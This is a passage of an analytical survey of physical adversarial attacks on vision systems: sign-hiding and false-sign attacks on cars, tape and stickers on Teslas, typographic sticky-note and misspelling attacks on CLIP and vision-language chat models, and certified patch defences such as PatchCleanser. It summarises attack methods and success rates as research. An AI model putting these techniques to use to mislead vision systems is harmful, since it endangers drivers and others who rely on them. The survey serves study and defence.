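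Three drives give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one combination. An attack that works on 60 per cent of drives would fail on all three about 6 per cent of the time. But every combination gave the same result on all three drives, which would be very unlikely if many of the attacks worked about half the time.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was one reason for the low success rate. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded on every trial as if the sign were still there. One second of exposure was enough, and the cars cleared the sign from memory only after passing its position.

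With this kind of memory, an attack can fool the image-recognition model in most camera frames and still not change what the car does. Model-level success is the share of frames in which the model gives the wrong answer. System-level success depends on what the car does when the driver needs the information. If a stop sign stays hidden for most of the approach but the car detects it once, the car remembers it and the attack fails at the system level.

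Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability *x* at each. If the chances are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

For an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough:

chance of making a sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

| Success at each moment | Hiding, 2 moments | Hiding, 5 moments | Appearing, 2 moments | Appearing, 5 moments |
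|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attack has to succeed at about 98 per cent of moments to hide a sign on 90 per cent of drives if the car has five moments to detect it. Wang and colleagues consider two to five moments realistic, because a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars could memorise it within one second. The number may be much higher. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds, and if it could memorise a sign from a single frame at 20 frames a second, it would have 54 chances to detect the sign. An attack that succeeded in 90 per cent of frames would then hide the sign on only about one drive in 300.

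These figures assume that success at each moment is independent of success at the others, which is seldom true of a physical mark. With an average success rate of 80 per cent, an attack has a 33 per cent chance of hiding a sign through five independent moments if all copies are equally good. The chance rises to 80 per cent if four copies in five always work and the fifth never does. Reproduction error can therefore reduce a hiding attack's success less than capture variation with the same average, because a good copy stays good throughout the approach.

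Wang and colleagues applied a version of the formula to measurements of real printed attacks on stop signs. They tested each method on the kind of model it was designed for and measured success in six distance ranges from 0 to 30 metres. They estimated the system-level success rate by averaging over common driving speeds and possible memorisation times.

| Method | Average over all distances | Weakest range | Estimated system-level success |
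|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average rate across the six distance ranges obscures this weakness. If the system has one chance to detect the sign in each range, the probability that it misses every time is the product of the six rates, which is less than 1 per cent. The published estimate of 6.6 per cent is higher because it includes faster drives and longer memorisation times, which leave fewer chances to detect the sign.

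The same calculation for attacks transferred to other research models lowers the average from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, closer to the 6.67 per cent measured on the cars. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the failures. The car tests don't show this, because the one car without such memory still detected the stop sign on all 18 drives past attacked signs, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Perhaps most of the attacks didn't transfer to the cars' models. An attack that worked at 40 per cent of moments would also look like a complete failure, since it would succeed five times in a row on only about one drive in a hundred.

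McAfee's strip changed the number the car read, rather than hiding a sign or creating a false one. Wang and colleagues leave attacks of this kind to future work, but they point out that the effect of memory would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the last reading before the sign determines the result, and if it doesn't, the first one does. Either way, an attack that succeeds at 80 per cent of moments would succeed on about 80 per cent of drives. With memory, it would then be easier to make a car misread a speed limit than to hide a sign from it, but harder than to make it detect a false one.

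### Making a sign appear

More recent tests on cars fit the prediction that false signs are easier to achieve. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design printed pictures that resemble street art or advertising but that a detector identifies as road signs. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, moving away between runs so that one run would not affect the next. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign on 97 per cent of runs.

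Memory probably contributes to the high rate, since one detection during the approach may be enough. The rate is also high because these designs transfer better to other models. In digital tests, where memory had no effect, they fooled eight detectors in an average of 82.7 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for SIB's version of the same attack. SIB worked almost every time on the model it was designed for but rarely on the others.

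Ma and colleagues also tested which features people and detectors use to recognise a stop sign. They generated pictures of signs that lacked one feature and showed them to 100 people and a detector. Without the word "STOP", people recognised the sign in 19 per cent of pictures and the detector in 82 per cent. Without the usual shape, people recognised it in 35 per cent and the detector in 62 per cent. A detector can therefore still recognise a stop sign after a change that usually prevents people from recognising it, which counts against a broad reading of Mobileye's claim that people and cameras are fooled alike. The result may not apply to speed limit signs, because they often differ only in their digits, which a camera has to read.

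These designs need a printer and an image generator, so someone with only a pen could not make them. The lottery advertisement needed only a changed number, and it already contained a 50 that the camera might have mistaken for a speed limit. Ordinary printed numbers can apparently cause the same kind of error without an attacker.

### Steering tests on small robots

Measuring an attack's success at the system level requires following an error all the way to the steering and brakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* did this on real hardware, but with small research robots that drove at 1 to 2 metres per second. Most of its attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken into the robot's software and could directly alter camera pictures or steering commands.

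The researchers came closest to testing a physical marking when they projected false lane lines onto the track. Over ten trials, the lines changed the steering by an average of 0.27 on the robot's own scale. A many-step digital attack changed it by 0.42, and overwriting the steering commands changed it by 0.72. The digital attack also overloaded the robot's computer, which processed 68.5 per cent fewer frames per second, compared with only 4 per cent fewer under the projected lines. A monitor that checks for a slow or overworked computer might therefore detect the digital attack and miss the lines. Tape on a road or sign wouldn't burden a car's computer either, but the researchers didn't test tape, and a robot that steers with a single camera is a poor model of a production car.

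## Handwritten words that mislead a model

McAfee's strip of tape probably worked by making one digit look like another, with no computed design. A handwritten word can also mislead a model. If someone puts a note reading "iPod" on an apple, some models label the apple an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The attacker needs legible handwriting, but doesn't need to run a search or have access to the model. Written commands that an AI agent might obey are a different kind of attack.

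### An apple labelled "iPod"

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) first described the attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. They put false handwritten labels on common objects, which often changed the model's answer. An apple with one of these labels, shown in The Decoder's news report, became the standard example. OpenAI stressed that the attack needs only pen and paper.

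Goh and colleagues gave no success rate for handwriting. In a larger test, they pasted a typed word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the model chose the intended label only after they added the text.

| Text added | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
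| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

All four are targeted attacks, which rarely worked with optimised lines. An attacker using text chooses which wrong label the model gives by writing that label or something related to it. A typical word would probably do worse than these, because the researchers picked the text by looking for parts of the model that reacted strongly to writing and by trying short label names until some worked. Eight typed copies are also more conspicuous than one note.

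### Why the word can outweigh the object

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. To classify a picture, the program compares its list v with the list w for each label, such as "a photo of an apple":

similarity = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The model chooses the label with the highest similarity. OpenAI's published models multiply the similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities, so a small difference in similarity can become a large difference in probability. If "apple" scores 0.25 and "iPod" scores 0.27, the model gives "iPod" a probability of 88 per cent.

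The list v has to represent everything in the picture, including any writing. A picture of an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it produces a list that partly matches both "apple" and "iPod". Nothing in the comparison specifies that the question is about the fruit and not the note.

CLIP learned to read because reading helped it in training. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) says that OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. For each picture, the model had to pick the right caption from a batch. If several pictures in a batch show bottles, the name on a label may be the best clue to which caption belongs to which picture. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, and the title of *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) refers to this repetition.

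Experiments on the model's internal parts support this account. Goh and colleagues found single units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Later researchers traced the attack to a small group of components, near the end of the picture encoder, that carry information about text into the final list. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) report in *QuISE* that switching off such components raised one CLIP-style model's accuracy on objects with handwritten notes from 70 to 89 per cent.

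### Photographs of 1,162 sticky notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine contributors wrote English words or short phrases on sticky notes, put each note beside an unrelated object and photographed the two together. They used nine smartphones and took the pictures indoors and outdoors, varying the light and angle. The 1,162 photographs include 660 kinds of object and 206 misleading words.

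The researchers then made two altered versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the note's colour. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard typeface, matching the colour of the ink. The three versions show the same scene, so differences in accuracy come from the writing.

They tested 99 CLIP-style models and 12 chat models, which answer questions using a picture encoder and a language model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that many such chat models use CLIP as their encoder. Each model tested had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the models.

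| Model | No word | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT-B-32, large training set | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B-32, small training set | 74.7 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

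Handwritten notes lowered the accuracy of the 99 CLIP-style models by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes lowered it more. The test made the attack easier because the misleading word was always one of the two possible answers. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't output "taxi" if "taxi" isn't on the list, although the word may still make it more likely to choose a related label.

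The two ViT-B-32 models have the same architecture, but the one trained on the small dataset was unaffected by the notes. That model was much worse at recognising objects, though, and had probably not learned to read. With a note in the picture, the two models were about equally accurate.

The choice of training pictures also matters. Two other models shared an architecture and drew on the same pool of web data, and both were about 98 per cent accurate without handwritten notes. With notes, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 89 per cent, and the other scored 71 per cent. The second model's developers had kept only pictures that an earlier CLIP model matched closely with their captions. Such a filter probably favours captions that repeat the writing in the picture, and so trains the new model to rely on writing too.

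### Handwriting against type

Comparing typed words with handwritten ones is close to a direct test of reproduction error, with the typed word as the design and the handwritten note as its copy. Typed words lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-style models by an average of 36 points, 10 more than handwritten words did.

Westerhoff and colleagues also counted how often the typed and handwritten words fooled a model on the same photograph. Among CLIP-style models with over 90 per cent accuracy on the photographs without words, the typed word worked on an average of 495 photographs. The handwritten word worked on 341 of these, or 69 per cent, and on only 18 where the typed word failed. Nara and Matsui's doodles for CLIP reached a similar rate, 66 per cent, only when the search simulated copying errors. The tasks differ, so the close match is partly coincidence, but the sticky notes reached their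 rate without any optimisation.

Handwritten words fooled the chat models slightly more often than typed ones, on an average of 325 photographs compared with 297. Only 201 photographs were in both groups, so handwriting and type often fooled a model on different photographs.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwriting in research. That is fair for the chat models, but for CLIP-style models typed words overstate how well handwritten ones work. The researchers added the type after taking the photograph, so it had none of the blur, shadow or tilt that affected the ink. Some of the gap therefore comes from capture variation, and reproduction error alone may account for less than the full 10 points.

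### The model has already practised on bad copies

Someone who designs a doodle has to simulate misplaced lines during the search, as in expectation over transformation, because the model's training pictures don't contain that pattern. An attacker who uses a word can skip this step, because the training pictures already contain the same words in many typefaces, handwriting styles, sizes and positions, and the model learned to connect all these versions of a word with one meaning.

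A word can therefore be crooked, uneven or a few centimetres out of place and still work, as long as the model can read it. Lu, Yin and Huang tested this on two chat models, using 600 pictures that contained misleading text. Some of their edits changed how the text looked, such as blurring it, halving its size, rotating it by 6 degrees or using another typeface. Others changed its meaning by deleting it, replacing it with a vague word or nonsense letters, or swapping 40 per cent of its characters for symbols.

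| Version of the picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Misleading text left as it was | 57.1% |
| Look of the text changed | 64.6% |
| Meaning changed or removed | 86.6% |
| No misleading text | 88.9% |

Changing the meaning of the text undid more than nine tenths of the damage, compared with about a quarter for changing its appearance. The changes in appearance were fairly mild, though, and much messier handwriting might mislead the model less often.

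The tolerance also covers only the kinds of writing that the model has learned. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP could understand some French, German, Spanish and Indonesian words, but they found no word in a non-Latin script that it understood. It could recognise that writing was Arabic or Chinese, and it associated the writing with a region. A perfectly written Chinese word for "iPod" on an apple would probably not have made CLIP classify the apple as an iPod.

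### Misspelled words and logos

Spelling mistakes don't always stop the attack either. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched a large collection of web pictures for text and graphics that push a model towards a chosen label without naming it. They pasted each candidate onto a few pictures from other classes, kept the candidates that most often produced the chosen label, and looked for the best position. "Senors" worked for the label "senior", and "J^P^N" for "Japan". Brown logos made models more likely to report brown hair.

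The most effective text and graphics succeeded in up to 90 per cent of cases, and combinations reached nearly 100 per cent. Text worked best, followed by logos containing text and then logos without any. Many of the designs also worked well on other models. The researchers counted only pictures that the model still labelled correctly when a mask covered the same spot, so the attacks did not succeed merely by hiding part of the object.

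Symbols replace two of the five letters in "J^P^N", or 40 per cent, the same share that Lu, Yin and Huang replaced to destroy a word's meaning. "J^P^N" may keep its meaning because ^ looks like an A without its crossbar, whereas a random symbol does not resemble the letter it replaces. If so, a slip of the pen should do less harm when the letter stays recognisable. But Qraitem and colleagues selected their misspellings from a large set because they worked, so an accidental misspelling would succeed less often. They also pasted everything in digitally and tested no handwriting.

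### Newer models and better-chosen words

The chat models that best resisted the sticky notes were mostly large. LLaVA's 34-billion-parameter version lost 14 points to handwriting and its 13-billion-parameter version lost 41, and Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model can make up for a weak picture encoder. When they rebuilt a small LLaVA model with an encoder that had resisted the notes better by itself, the model's accuracy with handwritten notes fell from 55 to 45 per cent. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference.

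Lu, Yin and Huang tested four other chat models on the same photographs. They also used a harder set of pictures, in which a vision-language model had chosen misleading text to suit each picture. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Handwritten notes | Typed notes | Text chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 99.0 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 86.8 | 11.3 |
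| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 89.2 | 17.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 67.6 | 4.5 |

An unrelated word on a sticky note hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so it is unlikely to be much of a threat to the strongest models of late 2026. Well-chosen text, shown in the last column, was far more damaging, though that column uses different pictures and questions, which may explain some of the difference. The text was also digital, but a person could copy it by hand as easily as any other text, so the hard part of the attack would be choosing the words.

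### What the attacker gives up

Anyone who passes the object can read the word. Unlike the taped speed limit sign, which a driver might also misread, a clock with a note saying "taxi" doesn't fool people, and they can take the note off. Sticky notes are common in offices and shops, so people may ignore them, but Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test this.

The attack also depends on the model's ability to read. An ordinary classifier that learned from numbered labels has never had to connect the written word "iPod" with the device. Qraitem and colleagues do cite a finding that classifiers trained on ImageNet connect Chinese characters with cartons, because the two often appear together in the dataset's pictures. But such a classifier reacts to the presence of the characters, not their meaning, so an attacker can't choose its answer by writing a different word.

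Iranmanesh and Liu had to work around this limit when they tested printed labels on a simulated household robot. They expected the labels to have no effect on the robot's original detector, which doesn't match pictures with text as CLIP does, so they added CLIP to the robot's software and let it overrule the detector. The attack then succeeded in 67.8 per cent of 59 test runs, and in some of them the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. They had selected these runs from 1,199 to avoid counting the robot's ordinary mistakes as successes. The success rate applies only to a robot modified in this way.

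People want models to read signs, labels and charts, so developers can't remove the weakness by making a model ignore all writing. Lu, Yin and Huang instead replace suspicious text with two irrelevant words in turn, and accept the new answer only if both replacements produce it. This corrected 68 to 75 per cent of the errors that misleading text had caused. But on questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80 per cent of its original score.

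## What an attacker with a marker pen needs, and what stands in the way

Anyone who can write can put a misleading word on an object. A computed marking has to be designed and then applied, and different people can do the two jobs. The designer needs programming skill, computing power, and access to the target model or a good substitute for it. The person who applies the marking needs only a picture to copy and a pen or some tape.

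Khachaturov and colleagues designed their tags on a server with four graphics cards, and the search was so slow that they limited their tests to 500 ImageNet photographs. The four people who copied designs around the paper cup were students aged 20 to 28 with no training in art or in the task. Each received a printed picture of the design and stuck black tape in the matching places. If this also works outside the laboratory, one skilled person could design markings for many unskilled people to copy.

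### Six premises

The argument that unskilled attackers are a realistic threat rests on six premises:

1. A skilled person can design a marking and share a sketch of it.
2. An unskilled person can copy the sketch.
3. The copy still makes the model err.
4. The copy also works on a model that the designer could not inspect.
5. The marking stays in place long enough to matter.
6. The model's error causes harm.

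There is strong evidence that skilled people can design markings, but most of their sketches would be of little use to anyone else. Khachaturov and colleagues, like Nara and Matsui, fitted each design to a single photograph, so the designer must know how the object looks from the camera's position. A strip of tape that turns a 3 into an 8 is easier to reuse, but it doesn't require a computed sketch.

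Untrained people have copied designs with pens, tape and image editors, and most of their copies worked when the design tolerated errors. The volunteers in the pen and tape studies had the design in front of them and no reason to hurry. Chalk may work too. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes ground patterns that mislead software which maps lanes and road edges from a car's cameras. When the researchers reproduced the main patterns by hand in chalk, the software added or removed map features as intended. They present this as a single case study, not a measure of how often the attack works.

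A hand-made copy can fool the model without producing the same wrong label as the original design, which is a problem only for an attacker who wants a particular error. In the pen study, most copies of robust designs changed the model's answer, but only 25.9 per cent gave the same wrong label as the digital design, excluding tags that had failed digitally and pictures whose label changed through printing and scanning alone. The ordinary design for the paper cup made the model answer "nail", but two of the four taped copies produced "bucket" and the other two "paintbrush".

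The premise that an attack will work on unseen models has the weakest support. Fewer than 30 per cent of the hand-drawn doodles that fooled one classifier also fooled another, and 28 of 30 transferred attacks failed on recent production cars. McAfee's tape misled a camera whose software the team had not seen, but the camera was old and the tape probably worked by changing the digit. Misleading words work on many models, but only on those that can read text.

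Ji and colleagues point out that an attacker often has to put up a physical marking in advance, so it stays visible for a long time. Researchers testing pens, tape and stickers have not measured how long such markings last before rain wears them off or someone removes them.

The road stickers sent a Tesla into the oncoming lane and the tape made one accelerate, but a driver could have intervened in both cases. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, likens the altered road to a booby trap and says it isn't a software fault. Tesla's reward programme paid up to $15,000 for reported faults, but the sticker report did not qualify. Dans's comparison explains why Tesla might not accept the blame, but the stickers could still cause injuries.

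No experiment supports all six premises at once. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 95 per cent. Repeating the same design on the same model would help less, because a design that doesn't transfer fails however many people copy it.

### Comparing the cases

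| Case | Knowledge of the model | Computing needed | Tools | Copying by untrained people | Physical testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line tags, Khachaturov and colleagues | Full | Four graphics cards | Pen or tape | Yes, four people in each test | Scanned prints and one paper cup |
| Doodles, Nara and Matsui | Full | About half an hour per run on one graphics card | Image editor | Yes, 20 people | None |
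| Scratches, Giulivi and colleagues | Output probabilities | Median of 27 queries on ImageNet | Software only | No | None |
| Ballot bubbles, Mahmood and colleagues | Full | Gradient search | Laser printer | No | Printed and scanned ballots |
| Stop-sign stickers, Eykholt and colleagues | Full | Gradient search | Printer | No | Real signs, filmed from a car |
| Black lines on roads, Boloor and colleagues | Outputs only | 1,000 simulated drives | Simulator only | No | None |
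| Road stickers, Jing and colleagues | Access to the car's software | Automated search | White stickers | No | One Tesla |
| Speed-limit tape, McAfee | None of the car's camera | None for the final strip | Black tape | No | Teslas from 2016 |
| Sticky notes, Westerhoff and colleagues | None | None | Pen and paper | Nine people, in their own handwriting | 1,162 photographs of real objects |

Untrained people copied computed designs only in the studies of tags and doodles, where the designers had full access to the model. In the tests that changed what a car did, the researchers placed the markings themselves. Handwritten words come closest to an attack that someone with little skill could carry out from start to finish, but they work only on models that recognize text, and people can read them too.

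### Why not cover the sign?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that security researchers should ask which attack a motivated person would choose. A stop sign, for example, is easier to cover or knock over than to mark with computed stickers. A fallen sign also defeats the model in any light, from any angle and at any image size, whereas a computed design may not transfer.

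More generally, Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker's limits depend on the goal. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can alter the picture to evade a copyright filter, but viewers must still be able to follow the fight. Someone trying to get past a guard must not look suspicious. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign has almost no such limits, and so may not need a design that leaves the sign readable.

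The objection also applies to some attacks that make a car misread one sign as another. An attacker who wants a car to read a higher speed limit could cover the real sign with a picture of one showing that limit. The picture would probably work on more cars than a few computed lines would, though drivers would see the false limit too.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) raise this doubt more broadly in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

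In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had found no incident stemming from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They then studied web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain, about 9,000 of them in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

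Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise in the field. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort, but that researchers seldom measure either. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

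The evidence mostly concerns phishing, where attackers can make money and try again thousands of times. It is less informative about signs and roads. An incident database can also miss cases, because an investigator might record a car misled by tape as an ordinary error. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects network intrusions, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds little new evidence.

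Dividing the labour weakens the argument somewhat. If one person designs a marking and a hundred copy it, only the designer has to compute anything, and the work per copy is small. But this applies only to designs that work on many objects, so it excludes a tag fitted to one photograph.

### What a less obvious marking could offer

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Khachaturov and colleagues say that a driver would not look twice at a stop sign with a little graffiti, although they did not test this on drivers. Someone who draws on a road sign can deny wanting to mislead a car, but would still have to admit damaging the sign.

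Someone trying to evade surveillance has a better reason to avoid an obvious attack. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from a site. Cameras compare visitors' faces with a list, and guards watch for suspicious behaviour but don't know every face. A bag over the head would hide a face from the cameras but alert the guards. Any wrong identity would do, so the poor results of targeted tags would matter less. However, the intruders could use any ordinary disguise that left their faces visible, so they might not need a computed marking.

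The same reasoning applies to a car that someone wants to hide from an aerial camera. The owner can't knock the car over or cover it with a bag and still drive it. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with printed patches fixed to car roofs. An undefended detector's average confidence that a car was present fell from 0.83 without a patch to 0.01 with one. The patches needed a printer, so the result is better evidence of a motive for a low-skill attack than of a method for one.

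### Use outside research

People deliberately defeat machines that read, but the known cases don't depend on computed designs. In Britain, some drivers fit "ghost" number plates, which look normal to people but roadside cameras can't read properly. The Week's *Ghost number-plates* describes reflective sprays, clear coatings and small changes to the characters, such as turning a B into an 8. Changing a character this way closely resembles McAfee's use of a strip of tape.

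The trade also shows that unskilled users can buy such a method. Investigators in Rochdale found more than 600 suppliers, some of them working in bedrooms and sheds. In September 2026, Jervis reported in *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* that as many as one in 15 cars may carry plates that evade the cameras, and that police had new technology to spot them.

There seem to be no confirmed cases of anyone using a computed drawing or sticker outside research, though such cases could easily go unnoticed. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. One category covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes on production systems, and that it isn't clear anyone else would want to carry out. The tests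 on Teslas fit that description.

### How PatchCleanser removes a patch it can't find

Simple filters can erase lines one pixel wide but leave thicker ones, so some researchers have looked for defences with a mathematical guarantee. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe one that works with any image classifier. They mainly consider an attacker who can change anything inside one small square, anywhere in the picture, but nothing outside it.

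The program hides parts of the picture behind blank square masks. It makes the masks large enough, and places them close enough together, that at least one of them hides the attacker's square completely wherever it is. The program then does the following:

1. It classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. If the answer stays the same throughout, it returns that answer.
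3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

A picture is certified if the classifier labels the unmarked version correctly under every pair of masks. No square of the assumed size can then change the final answer, because one of the masks, M, hides the square. With M in place, the classifier gets the same input as it would without the attack, so it answers correctly whatever second mask the program adds. If all the first answers agree, they therefore agree on the correct label. If the majority is wrong, M's correct answer is in the minority and passes the second test. A wrong minority answer always fails that test, because adding M restores the correct label.

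With 36 masks there are 666 cases to check, one for each single mask and each pair. On ImageNet, the defence's best version labelled 83.9 per cent of unmarked pictures correctly and certified 62.1 per cent against a square covering 2 per cent of the picture. It took about 0.67 seconds per picture, while a faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3 per cent. A car receives many frames a second, so the slower setting would be practical only on some frames or with more computing power.

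### Pen lines against square masks

In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a square covering 2 per cent of the area is about 32 pixels wide. In a grid of 36 masks spaced 33 pixels apart, each mask must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide to guarantee that one hides the square.

Suppose someone draws a line 100 pixels long and 3 pixels thick. It covers 300 pixels, less than a third of the square's 1,024. But a mask 64 pixels wide measures only about 90 pixels from corner to corner, so it can't hide the whole line, whatever the line's angle, and the certificate doesn't apply.

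A defender could use larger masks, but these hide more of the object. When Xiang and colleagues allowed for a square 112 pixels wide, which could contain this line at any angle, they certified only 20.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures. They also tried masks of several shapes, which together hide any upright rectangle covering up to 1 per cent of the picture, including very thin ones. This lowered the share of certified pictures from 68.2 to 49.8 per cent in a sample of 500. Such a rectangle could contain the 300-pixel line if it were horizontal or vertical, but not diagonal.

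Scattered marks are harder still to defend against. The program must use two masks to hide two small squares, and certification has to check combinations of four masks. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8 per cent of pictures against two squares that each covered 1 per cent of the picture, compared with 63.2 per cent against one square that covered 2 per cent.

A defence against four short strokes, each small enough to fit in a 32-pixel square, would need combinations of up to eight masks. With 36 masks, the number of combinations rises from 666 to about 41 million. Eight masks that don't overlap would hide 65 per cent of the picture, and the classifier would still have to recognise the object every time.

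| Marking | Ink, in pixels | Masks needed to hide it | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 32 pixels wide | 1,024 | 1 | 666 |
| One line, 100 by 3 pixels | 300 | No single 64-pixel mask can | Not covered |
| Four strokes, each 30 by 3 pixels | 360 | Up to 4 | About 41 million |

These calculations show where the guarantee stops applying. They don't show that scattered lines would defeat the defence in practice, because hiding one line out of four might be enough to restore the correct label. Khachaturov and colleagues don't report testing their tags against this or any other defence. Newer work still focuses on squares. *CertMask* (2025) tests its guarantee against single squares covering up to 3 per cent of a picture.

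### Training a model to recognise half-hidden signs

Even a square patch is hard to defend against on road signs, because the defence's mask can hide the symbol that gives the sign its meaning. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs. It certified only 1.7 per cent of the pictures with one ordinarily trained classifier and 4.8 per cent with another. On the smaller classifier, a mask at the edge caused errors in about 3 per cent of pictures, while each of the four central masks caused errors in 50 to 59 per cent. With that classifier, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

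Saxena and colleagues then trained both classifiers on signs partly hidden by pairs of the defence's own masks, favouring masks near the centre. This raised the certified shares to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent. No training can recover a digit that a mask hides completely, so many of the remaining failures may be speed limit signs. The researchers don't report separate results for those signs after the new training.

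With the larger classifier, the defence and new training together also lowered accuracy on unmarked signs from 99.2 to 93.7 per cent, while raising accuracy on signs with adversarial patches from 76.6 to 85.7 per cent. If all errors matter equally, this is an improvement only when more than about 38 per cent of signs carry a patch. Gilmer and colleagues raised a similar trade-off when they questioned the value of a stop-sign classifier that resists small changes but does worse on ordinary signs. Saxena and colleagues added all their patches digitally and designed them against the classifiers without the defence, so results could differ for a printed sticker or an attacker who knew about the defence.

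### Warnings instead of corrections

A defence can certify more pictures if it only has to give a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents HiCert, which hides each part of a picture in turn. It warns if any masked version gets a different label, or gets the same label with confidence below a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified 91.7 per cent of road-sign pictures against a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, compared with 74.3 per cent for an older method. On ImageNet, it certified 82.0 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for the older method. But HiCert also gave warnings on 48.6 per cent of the unmarked ImageNet pictures that the model had labelled correctly, compared with 16.0 per cent for the older method, and a car with a similar rate of false warnings would often need another source of information.

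The HiCert paper also reports tests with two patches and with arbitrary upright rectangles. Certified accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, and false warnings increased modestly. This is encouraging for a defender facing a few short strokes, but the guarantee still requires a set of masks that hides every mark at once.

Certificates like PatchCleanser's apply to unmarked test pictures with known labels. They estimate how robust a system is, but a car can't use them to check whether the picture from its camera is safe. *MRCert* (2026) describes a way to certify pictures that already carry an adversarial patch. The older method in its comparison certified none of these.

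### Training on random patches

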